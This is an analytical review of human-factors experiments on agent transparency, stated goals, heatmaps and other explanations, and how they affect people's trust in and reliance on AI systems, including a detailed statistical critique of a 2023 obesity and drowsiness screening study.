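*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out what operators should be able to see about an agent, meaning a robot or program that plans and acts with some independence. Its model builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people keep track of a changing scene by perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The model has a level of information for each step. Level 1 is the agent's goals, current state and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including constraints such as fuel. Level 3 is the outcome it expects, with the chance of success and any uncertainty.

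Suppose a planning agent proposes sending a boat to search a stretch of coast. Level 1 would be the search. Level 2 might be that the boat is the fastest vehicle with the right sensors, and level 3 that it should arrive in ten minutes unless fog slows it down.

Chen and colleagues drew on Lee and See's categories of purpose, process and performance, but their levels mix them. Level 1 contains the stated goal, the plan and the progress so far, and the agent's past record can appear at level 2 or level 3. An experiment that adds a whole level may therefore add several kinds of explanation at once.

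"Goal" can also mean either why designers built a system or what the system is trying to achieve at the moment. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes an earlier scheme by Lyons that separates the two for robots. A statement that a system screens for obesity gives the designers' reason, which is the same for every case, while a vehicle display gives the current aim, which changes from mission to mission.

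Chen and colleagues expected operators' trust to fall if the extra information revealed that an agent was unreliable. They also thought operators could sometimes do without a level, since someone short of time might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on college students, who each played the operator of a team of unmanned vehicles defending a base. For each mission, a simulated agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative, and the student picked one. Every student did eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports. The students got this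 information from four messages they read before each mission, two of which were relevant.

The simplest display showed only the plan, for example "A1 sector search on friendly boat". The second added the agent's reasoning, in text and in a pie chart with a wedge for each factor, such as speed or coverage. The fullest display also marked what the agent was unsure about, by making the wedges and vehicle icons see-through and adding notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

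The first two columns of figures below come from Bhaskara's reported results. The last two are calculated from the first two, assuming that the alternative plan was right whenever the first choice was wrong.

| Display | Accepted the first choice when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong | Right decisions overall | Agreement with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% | 64% |
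| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% | 63% |

Students agreed with the agent about equally often with all three displays, but they made far more correct decisions with the fuller ones. The explanations helped them tell right plans from wrong ones, which agreement rates alone would not have shown. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped students both accept right plans and reject wrong ones. Information about uncertainty made no reliable difference when the plan was right, but it led students to reject significantly more of the wrong plans.

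The task was well suited to explanations because the students knew things that the agent had not considered. For example, if the commander wanted a quiet approach and the agent gave only speed and coverage as reasons, a student could see what was missing. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that confidence scores would help when users know things that the system does not. The agent's supporting information was also always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong, which real systems can't guarantee.

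Students trusted the agent's suggestions and decisions more with the fullest display than with the plan alone, but their trust in its analysis of information did not change. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of experiments based on the model, suggests that notes about uncertainty can increase trust because users come to trust an agent's ability to recognise its own limits.

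But higher trust does not always come with better decisions. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara also reviews, people guided a convoy while an agent recommended route changes. They accepted the fewest wrong recommendations, and trusted the agent least, when it gave a reason such as dense fog. When the agent also gave the age of the fog report, trust rose and the improvement in decisions disappeared.

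The fuller displays did not measurably increase workload or response time for Mercado and colleagues' students. The 2018 review reports that people in the follow-up by Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, again performed best with the fullest display and reported no more workload, but took longer to decide.

### Why the vehicle experiments do not test a stated goal

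Each display in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues contained everything in the one before, so the plan (level 1) was always on the screen. The differences between the rows of the table show what the students gained when the display added reasoning and then information about uncertainty. The experiment can't show the effect of level 1, because every display included it, or whether information about uncertainty would have worked without the reasoning.

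*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes the three levels as independent. If so, experimenters could show or hide each one separately, which gives eight possible displays. Mercado and colleagues used three of them. The follow-up was even less of a test of goals, because it dropped the plan-only display and started with plan and reasoning together. The same review describes an experiment with a simulated robot mule that carried a squad's supplies, in which the robot's current goal also appeared on all four displays.

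Even a display without level 1 might have revealed little about goals, because "A1 sector search on friendly boat" describes an action, and the students already knew the mission's objective.

### A security robot with stated intentions

Experiments on security robots did vary what people were told about a robot's intentions. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021) showed 320 people a video of a robot guarding an entrance. The robot let visitors in if it could verify their credentials and otherwise told them to return to the security checkpoint. It carried a nonlethal weapon, which it used on one of the three visitors. The study combined two levels of reliability with four statements of the robot's social intent, and about 40 people saw each combination.

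Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, used a very similar video to study gender differences. The robot refuses to admit a man, who looks confused and steps closer to scan his badge again. The robot then flashes a high-intensity strobe light at him. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault. They measured trust as willingness to rely on the robot, and trustworthiness as how able, benevolent and honest it seemed.

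In the 2021 experiment, the robot's reliability affected both trust and trustworthiness, but the study's abstract reports an effect of stated intent only on trustworthiness. The abstract reports no interaction between reliability and intent. Hearing about the robot's intentions apparently changed people's opinion of its character without clearly changing how willing they were to rely on it.

*The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022), a follow-up with 340 people, found that stated intent did affect trust. Participants trusted the robot more when the researchers described its intent as benevolent rather than self-protective. This comparison can't show whether the benevolent description raised trust or the self-protective one lowered it. The second seems at least as likely, because an armed robot that puts its own safety first is alarming.

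The follow-up also found several interactions between intent and the robot's authority to make decisions. Intent seemed to matter most when the robot had discretion over how to act on it. If so, a stated goal may matter less for a system that only labels pictures, which has no such discretion.

The security robot studies measured opinions. Participants did not have to accept or reject the robot's decisions, so the results cannot show whether knowing its intentions would have helped anyone catch its mistakes.

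An earlier study of 364 people, *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), did look at how ready people were to act. It found that users were more willing to help a robot that stated its limitations, but that stating its intentions had no such effect. A stated limitation is a rough form of reliability information, and it tells people where the robot will need their help.

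### Are stated goals informative?

The main argument for stating goals is that people understand agents through their intentions. If we know what someone wants and believes, we can predict what they will do in situations where we have never seen them. Software engineers use the same idea in the beliefs, desires and intentions framework, which describes a program by its information about the world, the goals it might pursue and the goals it has committed to. Chen and colleagues built this framework into their model. Lyons also gives a practical reason. If a robot may override a human order, its operator should know beforehand that this can happen and why.

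A stated goal can help users catch mistakes in individual cases, although the statement never changes. A driver who knows that a route planner minimises fuel can expect it to choose slow roads, and can overrule it when in a hurry. The vehicle agent made some errors of this kind, in which its plan did not fit what the commander wanted.

The main objection is that a stated goal is cheap. A designer can add the same sentence to a good system or a bad one, and in that case it is hardly evidence of anything. Suppose that 70% of systems really do pursue the user's interests, and that 95% of those carry a statement to that effect, but so do 90% of the others. A user who sees the statement should raise their estimate from 70% to only about 71%:

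$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.70}{0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.90 \times 0.30} \approx 0.71$$

Users also can't check a stated goal against a single case. A robot might flash a strobe at a confused visitor whether its goal is to protect the people inside a building or to protect itself. To infer the goal from behaviour, users need cases in which different goals would lead to different actions. An accuracy figure is also easy to doubt, but users can check it by counting right and wrong answers as they go.

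The objection is weaker when the statement is specific and someone can verify it. "This planner minimises fuel" rules out far more behaviour than "this robot is here to help", which rules out almost none. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* suggests that the public may more readily accept robots authorised to use force if information about their intent-based programming is available. That information would be harder to fake than a sentence on a screen if an independent expert could inspect the program.

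### Robots that share the user's priorities

A robot can share a user's goals without stating them. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested the effect of having shared goals in a simulated search for gunmen in a town. Students visited 40 sites per mission. At each one, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and an AI system recommended either going straight in or waiting about 15 seconds for an armoured robot. A student who met a gunman without the armoured robot lost 5 points of health.

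The right choice depends on how much health matters compared with time. Let $w$ be the weight on health and $1-w$ the weight on time. Leaving aside the system's planning about the student's future trust, it should recommend the armoured robot when

$$w\,p\,H > (1-w)\,C$$

where $p$ is the chance of a threat, $H$ is the cost of an injury and $C$ is the cost of the delay. Suppose that $H$ is 10 and $C$ is 3. A system that weights health and time equally will recommend the armoured robot when the chance of a threat is above 30%. If the weight on health is 0.8, the threshold falls to 7.5%. At a site with a 20% chance of a threat, the two systems will give opposite advice, and each will be right by its own priorities.

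Every student did one mission with each of three versions of the system. One assumed that the student had the same weights as it did. Another estimated the student's weights to predict the student's trust and behaviour, but used its own weights for its recommendations. The adaptive version replaced its own weights with its estimate of the student's. Both learning versions inferred the weights from the student's choices. For example, if a student waited for the armoured robot at a fairly safe site, a high weight on health became more probable.

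In the first experiment, with 30 students, the system started learning from a good estimate of what students in general care about. Adapting to individuals made no significant difference to trust, agreement or performance, probably because the starting estimate left little mismatch to correct. Students were somewhat less inclined to rely on the adaptive version than on the one that did not learn. Bhat and colleagues suggest that its adjustments may have made it seem less predictable.

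In the second experiment, the learning started with no information about students' priorities. The 24 students trusted the adaptive version most, rating it 0.65 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.42 for the version that did not learn and 0.45 for the one that learned without adapting. They also followed about 36 of the adaptive version's 40 recommendations, compared with 28 or 29 for the others, and reported less frustration with it.

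Their performance did not improve significantly. Bhat and colleagues scored each mission by the health and time remaining, weighted by the priorities the student had stated beforehand. The adaptive version averaged 51.6 points, compared with 45.9 and 49.1 for the other two. Scores varied so much among the 24 students that a real benefit could easily have gone undetected. Students may also have limited the effect of the mismatched versions on their scores by rejecting more of their advice, which would mean they had noticed the mismatch from the recommendations alone.

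The three versions differed in the goals behind their advice, not in how they described those goals, so the gain in trust came from the match between the system's priorities and the user's. Measuring the effect of stating the goals would take an experiment with matched and mismatched systems, each with and without a truthful account of its weights. A useful statement would lead people to reject the mismatched system's advice at sites like the one with a 20% chance of a threat, where the difference in priorities changes the advice, and to keep accepting it elsewhere.

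## A stated purpose and a heatmap together: screening for obesity and drowsiness

Unlike the vehicle experiments, the 2023 study by Maehigashi and colleagues compared people who saw the system's goal with people who did not. The researchers made the same comparison for heatmaps, and deliberately made some heatmaps harder to understand. They used one task that people found easy and one that people found hard, and tested both delegation and acceptance.

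### Making heatmaps easier or harder to understand

In the easy task, people judged whether a body shape was normal or obese from computer-generated pictures of women. In the hard task, they judged whether a person was awake or drowsy from a picture of the person's face. People may have found this difficult because a still picture cannot show how long someone's eyes stay shut.

The researchers trained two neural networks for each task, one meant to produce interpretable Grad-CAM heatmaps and one meant to produce confusing ones. They removed the image backgrounds only for the more interpretable networks, so the others could still respond to backgrounds. The more interpretable drowsiness network also started from weights learned on a large collection of faces.

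A confusing heatmap could still be faithful. If a network responds to the wall behind a person, a heatmap that highlights the wall is accurate. A user who trusts the system less after seeing it has learned something true, so a drop in trust could mean that the explanation worked.

It also means that participants with confusing heatmaps were working with a different network, which could have a different accuracy and make different mistakes.

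In Experiment 1, the researchers checked whether people saw the difference. They recruited 200 people through Yahoo! Japan and dropped 71 who failed an attention check, leaving 129. Each person saw 100 pictures from one network, with the heatmap beside the original. For each picture, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they could interpret how the AI reached its answer, then classified the picture themselves.

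The researchers kept the 50 highest-rated heatmaps from each more interpretable network and the 50 lowest-rated from each less interpretable one. The ratings of the two selected groups differed significantly in both tasks. But the researchers had used these same ratings to select the heatmaps, so they would have found a difference even if the networks' heatmaps had been equally good to begin with. A new group of raters would have given a fairer test.

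The gap in ratings was also much larger for drowsiness. Whether a heatmap came from the more or the less interpretable network accounted for about 25% of the variance in drowsiness ratings but only about 7% in obesity ratings (these partial figures exclude variance due to the other factors). If interpretability affected trust only in the drowsiness task, the reason could be that the heatmaps differed more there.

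Experiment 1 also showed that people were more accurate than the AI in all four conditions.

### What participants saw

Experiment 2 began with 250 new participants and ended with 209, who each judged 50 pictures. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one task, to delegation or acceptance, to seeing the stated goal or not, and to more interpretable heatmaps, less interpretable heatmaps or none. Each of the 24 combinations had about nine people.

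In the delegation procedure, participants saw the AI's answer and any heatmap only for the pictures they left to the AI. In the acceptance procedure, they saw both for every picture before accepting or rejecting the answer.

In the obesity task, the stated goal was "to screen for obesity based on body shape" for healthcare counselling. In the drowsiness task, it was "to detect a state of fatigue based on expressions of drowsiness", also for healthcare counselling.

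These sentences probably told participants little that was new. Anyone who labels 50 pictures of bodies "normal" or "obese" can work out that the system screens for obesity from body shape. The main addition was the mention of counselling, which doesn't help anyone judge a picture. The drowsiness sentence also introduced fatigue, although the participants and the AI were judging drowsiness. Someone could reasonably wonder whether a drowsy face is good evidence of fatigue, and the obesity task raises no similar doubt.

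The researchers asked participants to get as many answers right as possible. To make the AI seem more realistic, they also told participants it was learning from their answers and becoming smarter. This detail mattered when the researchers tried to explain their results.

### Cognitive and emotional trust

Participants rated their cognitive trust (expecting the AI to perform well) and their emotional trust (feeling comfortable with it) after every ten pictures, five times in all. The two can differ, as when a patient thinks a surgeon is excellent but still feels uneasy with them.

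The distinction comes from research on trust between people. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) traces it to the psychologist McAllister, and notes that later studies found the two kinds of trust to be highly correlated but distinguishable.

Cognitive and emotional trust may affect delegation and advice-taking differently. *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption* (Komiak and Benbasat, 2006) studied programs that recommend products to online shoppers. Cognitive trust affected people's intention to delegate to the program only through emotional trust, but it also directly affected their intention to use the program as a decision aid. So a shopper who thinks a program is competent might take its advice, but will hand over the decision only if they also feel comfortable with it.

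Cognitive trust does not always depend on competence. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) varied a robot's competence and its attentiveness to the user. When the robot was attentive, 68% of participants expressed high cognitive trust even if it performed poorly, compared with 72% if it performed well. Perhaps a tidy heatmap can also keep trust high when a system performs poorly.

Maehigashi and colleagues excluded 21 people who at some point replied that none of the eight words for cognitive trust applied to the AI. These people had given no rating to analyse, but some of them may have been unwilling to credit the AI with any competence. If an explanation made that reaction more or less common, the exclusion would hide part of its effect.

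### How structural equation modelling works

The researchers analysed the results with structural equation modelling (SEM), which estimates several regressions at once. Researchers draw a diagram with arrows, called paths, from each supposed cause to its supposed effect. For each path, software then estimates how much the effect changes when that cause changes and the others stay the same.

SEM can also include latent variables, which can't be measured directly, such as cognitive trust. The software estimates cognitive trust from what the eight word ratings have in common and treats anything specific to a single word as noise.

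In simplified form, the final model for each task and procedure amounts to three equations:

$$C = a_1P + a_2H + a_3S + a_4R + \text{error}$$

$$E = b_1P + b_2H + b_3S + b_4R + b_5C + \text{error}$$

$$U = c_1C + c_2E + \text{error}$$

$C$ is cognitive trust, $E$ is emotional trust and $U$ is use, meaning the share of ten pictures that the participant delegated or the share of answers they accepted. $P$ is 1 if the participant saw the stated goal and 0 if not, and $H$ is 1 if they saw heatmaps and 0 if not. $S$ is the average interpretability of the heatmaps shown, as rated in Experiment 1, and $R$ is the AI's accuracy over the ten pictures.

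An indirect effect is the product of the effects at each step. If the stated goal raises cognitive trust by 0.2 and each unit of cognitive trust raises use by 0.5, the goal raises use by 0.1 through cognitive trust.

The software finds the numbers that most closely reproduce the correlations in the data. If even the best numbers reproduce them badly, the model does not fit. A good fit does not prove that the arrows point the right way, because a model with some arrows reversed may fit equally well.

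The researchers' original model did not fit the data in any of the four combinations of task and procedure. They then added a path from cognitive to emotional trust, as Komiak and Benbasat had done, and added the AI's accuracy as an influence on both kinds of trust. The revised models all fitted well. Both changes are sensible, but the researchers made them after the original model failed and tested them on the same data, so the good fit would be more convincing if it had held up with new participants.

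### What the explanations did to trust

The table shows the significant effects on trust for each task and procedure.

| Task and procedure | Stated goal | Showing a heatmap | Higher interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity (easier), delegation | None | None* | None* |
| Obesity (easier), acceptance | Raised cognitive trust | None | None |
| Drowsiness (harder), delegation | Lowered cognitive trust | Lowered emotional trust* | Raised emotional trust* |
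| Drowsiness (harder), acceptance | None | Lowered both kinds | Raised both kinds |

The asterisks mark an inconsistency in the published paper. When the researchers report their individual results, they place both heatmap effects on delegation in the obesity task, but elsewhere they place them in the drowsiness task. They say the drowsiness results partly supported their prediction about how interpretability affects delegation. In the discussion they treat interpretability as having had no effect in the obesity task, and in the conclusion they mention heatmap effects only for the harder task. They most likely wrote "obesity" twice when they meant "drowsiness", and the table follows that reading.

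One of their verdicts does not quite fit either reading. They predicted that merely showing a heatmap would have no effect, and they count this as supported in three of the four models, even though they report negative effects in two.

The inconsistency matters because the researchers' main claim about heatmaps is that they affect trust in harder tasks. If the delegation effects came from the obesity task, heatmaps affected trust in the easy task too. The inconsistency doesn't affect the acceptance results, which the researchers always attribute to the drowsiness task.

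To explain the pattern, Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that people could easily see how good the AI was in the obesity task, so they had little need for a heatmap to justify its answers. This was harder to see in the drowsiness task, so people may have looked to the heatmap for a justification and lost trust when they did not find one. The researchers also suggest that the more interpretable face heatmaps may have made the AI seem more human, which would explain a rise in emotional trust.

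On the stated goal, they point out that participants in the acceptance procedure saw all the AI's answers. When the task was also easy, participants could see how well the AI was doing and might welcome the statement of its goal. When the task was hard and many of the AI's answers stayed hidden, participants might doubt that statement.

This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The stated goal raised trust when people accepted answers in the easy task and lowered it when people delegated in the hard one. The two situations differ in both task and procedure, so either could explain the opposite effects, as could the wording about fatigue. A significant effect in one model and none in another also does not show that the two effects differ, which the researchers would have needed to test directly.

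Because there was only one task at each difficulty level, the effect of difficulty could not be separated from that of other differences between faces and bodies. A related conference report, *Influence of using XAI on trust* (Maehigashi, Kikuchi and Yamada, 2023), again found that the effect of explanations depended on task complexity. The team turned to visual search, which makes it easier to vary difficulty within one task, in *Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI*.

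### Did heatmaps themselves lower trust?

The paper concludes that "just displaying the heatmaps" lowered trust in the harder task. The model does not show that people who saw heatmaps trusted the AI less than people who did not, although readers could easily take the conclusion that way.

The reason is in how the researchers coded the data. Heatmaps had interpretability ratings from 1 to 5, and participants without heatmaps got a 0. In the model, a heatmap's total effect on cognitive trust is therefore

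$$a_2 + a_3S$$

The path $a_2$ is the effect of showing a heatmap with an interpretability of 0, which no heatmap can have because the scale starts at 1.

If, for example, $a_2$ is −1.0 and $a_3$ is 0.4, a heatmap rated 1 lowers trust by 0.6, one rated 2.5 leaves it unchanged, and one rated 4 raises it by 0.6. An analyst could truthfully report that showing a heatmap had a negative effect, even if most heatmaps in the experiment were rated above 2.5 and raised trust. The negative effect of showing a heatmap and the positive effect of interpretability are the intercept and slope of the same line. In the table, they always appear together for the same kind of trust.

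The coding also makes the two effects hard to separate. Suppose a third of the records had no heatmap, a third had heatmaps rated 2.5 on average and a third had heatmaps rated 3.5. The variables for showing a heatmap and for interpretability would then have a correlation of about 0.96. Estimates for such similar variables are imprecise, and when one is too low by chance, the other tends to be too high.

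Comparing average trust across the three heatmap groups would have been simpler and answered the practical question of whether a designer should show the heatmap. The model's estimates, if sound, do support the claim that confusing heatmaps are worse for trust than clear ones in the drowsiness task.

### Five records per person

Maehigashi and colleagues grouped each participant's 50 pictures into five records of ten. The sample sizes they list for the four models (249, 274, 250 and 259) are counts of these records. The 1,032 records came from only 209 people, or about 50 for each model.

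Five ratings from one person contain less information than one rating from each of five people, because someone who trusts the AI after 20 pictures will probably still trust it after 30. If a person's records have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other and there are $m$ of them, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 250 records, five per person, and a correlation of 0.8 between records from the same person, the effective sample size is about 60 records. An analysis that treats all 250 as independent will understate its margins of error by about half. Tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time will give one about a third of the time.

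Each of the four models had six paths from the explanations to trust, and eight of these 24 paths were significant. With that error rate, we would expect about eight significant paths even if none of the explanations had any effect. If the correlation were only 0.5, we would still expect about six.

These figures rest on an assumed correlation, and they apply only if the researchers did not correct for repeated records. The paper mentions no such correction. It mentions robust estimation, but by itself this deals with ratings that do not follow a bell curve. The researchers also calculated that their samples gave them ample statistical power, but they based this on the number of records and calculated the power to detect a badly fitting model rather than an effect of an explanation.

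The effects may still be real, but the results are weak evidence until someone repeats the experiment or reanalyses the data with people as the unit of analysis. Some versions of SEM are made for repeated measurements, and *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) applies one to trust that changes over time.

### Higher trust went with less use

In the drowsiness task, participants with higher cognitive trust used the AI less. In the statistical model, the paths from cognitive trust to delegation and acceptance were both negative, the opposite of what most researchers in the field would predict.

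Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that participants who thought well of the AI wanted to help it learn. The researchers had told all participants that the AI learned from their answers, so people might have answered more pictures themselves to teach it. That is possible, but less likely given that participants were instructed to get as many answers right as they could.

A statistical explanation is at least as likely. Cognitive and emotional trust are highly correlated, and when a regression includes two highly correlated causes, one of them can get a negative path even though it goes with more use overall. With standardised variables, the path from cognitive trust to use is

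$$c_1 = \frac{r_{CU} - r_{EU}\,r_{CE}}{1 - r_{CE}^2}$$

where each $r$ is the correlation between the two variables in its subscript. If cognitive trust correlates 0.30 with use, emotional trust correlates 0.45 with use, and the two kinds of trust correlate 0.80 with each other, then $c_1$ is about −0.17. People with more cognitive trust would use the AI more, and the path would still be negative.

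The order of events is another problem. Participants rated their trust after each set of ten pictures, but the model uses that rating to explain their use of the AI during the same ten pictures. In the delegation procedure, people who delegated more also saw more of the AI's answers. If many of those answers looked wrong, these people would have rated their trust lower afterwards. Trust and use would then be negatively related even if no one had used the AI less because they trusted it.

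Whatever the cause, the negative path from cognitive trust to delegation makes the results harder to apply. In the delegation version of the drowsiness task, the stated goal lowered cognitive trust, and lower cognitive trust went with more delegation. If the model is taken literally, the stated goal increased delegation through cognitive trust, although its effect through emotional trust could cancel this out. A designer who read only that the stated goal lowered trust would probably expect less delegation.

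### Would less trust have been a mistake?

The paper introduces algorithm aversion, people's tendency to avoid an AI system even when it is clearly better than they are, but the AI in this study was worse than the people. If Experiment 1 is a good guide, participants who avoided the AI were mostly right to do so.

For example, suppose a person gets 90% of the pictures right and an AI gets 75%. If the person delegates 40% of the pictures at random, their combined accuracy is 84%. If an explanation discourages them from delegating and they hand over only 20%, it rises to 87%. Delegating would raise their accuracy above 90% only if they could pick out pictures on which the AI was more likely to be right than they were.

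People's advantage may have been smaller in Experiment 2, where they had five seconds to look. The paper mentions no time limit in Experiment 1, and the raters there saw a heatmap before answering.

Acceptance rates are even harder to interpret. A participant who ignores the AI completely can judge the picture alone and then click "accept" whenever the AI happens to agree. With the same accuracy figures and unrelated mistakes, the two would agree on 70% of the pictures:

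$$0.90 \times 0.75 + 0.10 \times 0.25 = 0.70$$

So an acceptance rate of 70% is consistent with no reliance on the AI. Recording what participants thought before they saw the AI's answer would have shown whether they relied on it. The researchers also knew which of the AI's answers were right, but the model used only the overall acceptance rate. It therefore cannot show whether a stated goal or a heatmap helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

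The researchers' model included the AI's observed accuracy, but they never showed participants an accuracy figure. The steps they describe also include no feedback on which answers were right, so participants could judge the AI only against their own opinion. The experiment therefore compares a stated goal with a heatmap, but compares neither with reliability information. A sentence such as "this system gets 75 of 100 faces right, and most people get 90" would have been much more useful for participants' decisions, especially in the drowsiness task, where they had the most trouble judging the AI themselves.

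### Newer tests of clearer explanations

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) supports the finding that clearer explanations raise trust, with an experiment that avoids some of these problems. In it, 128 people saw visual explanations from seven scenarios, including heatmaps and charts, with and without an interpretation written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can read images. The visual explanation was the same in both conditions, so the difference in trust could not come from a different underlying network, as it could with the obesity and drowsiness heatmaps.

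The text raised people's sense that they understood the AI by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26 points. Felt understanding rose most among people with the least experience of such explanations. In a mediation analysis, which separates the direct and indirect parts of an effect, some of the rise in trust seemed to come from this feeling of understanding. But Truss and colleagues did not test whether people actually understood the AI, and a fluent paragraph can make people feel that they do whether or not the AI is right.

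Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, examined how such a rise in trust affects decisions. In their study, 200 people classified prices with help from an AI, and some of them also saw which features had led to each of its recommendations. Each person answered before seeing the recommendation, so the researchers could count how often someone switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

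The explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer switches from right to wrong. But perceived transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence, which is close to cognitive trust, and with a feeling that the AI was responsible for the outcome. Both were associated with more switches from right to wrong. As in the obesity and drowsiness study, the researchers measured trust but did not manipulate it, so the link from trust to bad decisions is a correlation. They found no comparable effects on switches from wrong to right, so extra corrections did not offset the extra mistakes.

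## Which explanations to show, and how many at once

In the 2023 screening experiment, each participant saw at most one stated goal and one heatmap per picture. Designers can now produce far more explanations, since a language model can write a justification for any answer in seconds. They need to know which explanations are worth showing, and whether showing several works better than showing one.

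### A bare answer for simple tasks, a heatmap for complex ones

Maehigashi and colleagues examined this in the visual search study that followed the screening experiment. They were concerned that too much explanation could overload users and lead them to trust the AI inappropriately. Experiment 1 used a classic visual search task to measure how the type of explanation affected trust. They designed displays based on those results for Experiment 2, which measured how well people did at a more practical task, identifying things in pictures.

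Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Experimental investigation of XAI design for visual task*, list the results of each experiment:

| Experiment | Simple task | Complex task |
|---|---|---|
| 1: trust | The AI's answer alone raised trust | Highly interpretable heatmaps raised trust |
| 2: performance | The answer alone beat several explanations | The answer with a highly interpretable heatmap beat several other explanations |

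The Cognitive Science Society's proceedings contain only a one-page abstract of this work. Neither that abstract nor the one for the Japanese conference gives the number of participants, the size of any effect, or the explanations included in the fuller displays. The results are therefore a reason to test a heatmap on a hard task, but a designer can't use them to estimate how much it would help.

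The abstracts compare performance on the complex task with the heatmap against performance with several other explanations, but not with the AI's answer alone. So the heatmap may have helped people, or it may only have done less harm than a crowded screen. The abstracts also don't report how often the AI was right, so people may have done better by catching its mistakes or by agreeing with it more.

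A heatmap should be more useful in a harder search. A red letter among green ones stands out immediately, so users can check the AI's answer of "present" without help. If the target is a T among dozens of Ls, they may have to look at the letters one by one, and a heatmap that marks the right place lets them check that place directly. It helps much less when the AI answers "absent", because there is no single place to check.

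### Overload and persuasion

In a later 2024 study by the same team, showing several explanations together raised trust and acceptance without improving performance. Either cognitive load or bias could explain this.

Cognitive load is the mental effort it takes to process information and do a task. If load is the problem, each extra explanation uses up attention that people need for the picture. We would then expect people to take longer and make more mistakes, particularly on hard tasks, and shorter or clearer explanations to remove most of the harm. Overloaded people might also accept more answers because they have given up checking them.

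According to the bias account, people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the answer is right. If so, showing more explanations should raise trust and acceptance even if people barely read them, and an empty explanation should raise them almost as much as an informative one. Making the explanations easier to read would not solve the problem and could make it worse.

Bias can easily raise acceptance without changing performance. In a two-choice task, the gains and losses cancel out if the extra answers people accept are right as often as they are wrong.

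The evidence on cognitive load is mixed. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) cites a study by Herm that used chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, in which the type of explanation affected cognitive load. It also cites Wang and co-authors, who found no significant difference in load between people who saw explanations and people who saw only the AI's answers.

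*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) gives more direct evidence of persuasion. It measured how often people switched from their own answer to the AI's. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw text explanations switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text hardly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. People with AI experience did better with text, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong, which suggests that the same explanation can inform one group of users and mislead another. With bar charts, the experienced group switched slightly more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%).

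More detail can also raise trust without a matching gain in accuracy. *hallucination可視化における主観的評価と情報取得の正確性のギャップ*, a Japanese paper by Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, tested displays that mark possible errors in a language model's answers. People looked up information with the displays at four levels of detail. Finer detail made the display seem more useful and trustworthy, but gains in accuracy levelled off.

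An eye-tracking study of AI recommendations for nurses' shift plans, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), gives the bias account only partial support. Participants welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but spent less of their attention on the plan they were supposed to judge. The paper concludes that the explanations served as reassurance and replaced checking. It compares them to "placebic" explanations, which raise trust just by being present. But the bias account predicts that acceptance should rise, and neither acceptance nor confidence changed significantly. People might also look at the plan less because a good explanation has already told them what they need.

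### Six kinds of help with choosing a meal

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six kinds of help and showed them one at a time. Their 108 participants looked at pictures of two meals and chose the one that would keep blood sugar more stable in a person with type 2 diabetes. Each participant judged 20 pairs and answered three times for each pair: alone, after seeing the AI's choice, and after getting one kind of help. Eighteen people got each kind.

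| Help | What participants saw or did | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text explanation | Read a short reason, such as fewer carbohydrates | Significant gain (p = 0.018) |
| Visual explanation | Saw the foods marked and labelled in the pictures | No significant gain (p = 0.673) |
| Confidence levels | Saw the AI's confidence and an estimate of their own chance of being right | Significant gain (p = 0.004) |
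| Performance display | Saw a chart of how often they and the AI had been right so far | No significant gain (p = 0.092) |
| Questions | Read questions about how the foods affect blood sugar | No significant gain (p = 0.302) |
| Own ratings | Rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI | No significant gain (p = 0.674) |

The paper is inconsistent about some of these results. Its abstract calls the gain from the performance display significant, although the p-value is 0.092. The paper also confuses text and visual explanations in places, and one passage credits the visual ones with the gain in accuracy. The table follows the abstract and discussion on which type produced that gain.

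Participants who got visual explanations rated the AI's reliability higher afterwards (6.00 on average, up from 5.28, p = 0.005), but their trust did not rise (5.06, down from 5.33, p = 0.421). The mix-up of labels does not affect this finding, because with text explanations, too, reliability ratings rose significantly and trust ratings did not. People can evidently come to think a system is more reliable without trusting it more. The explanations may not have caused the change, though. Participants gave their first ratings before using the system, so their later ratings also reflect what they thought of its answers.

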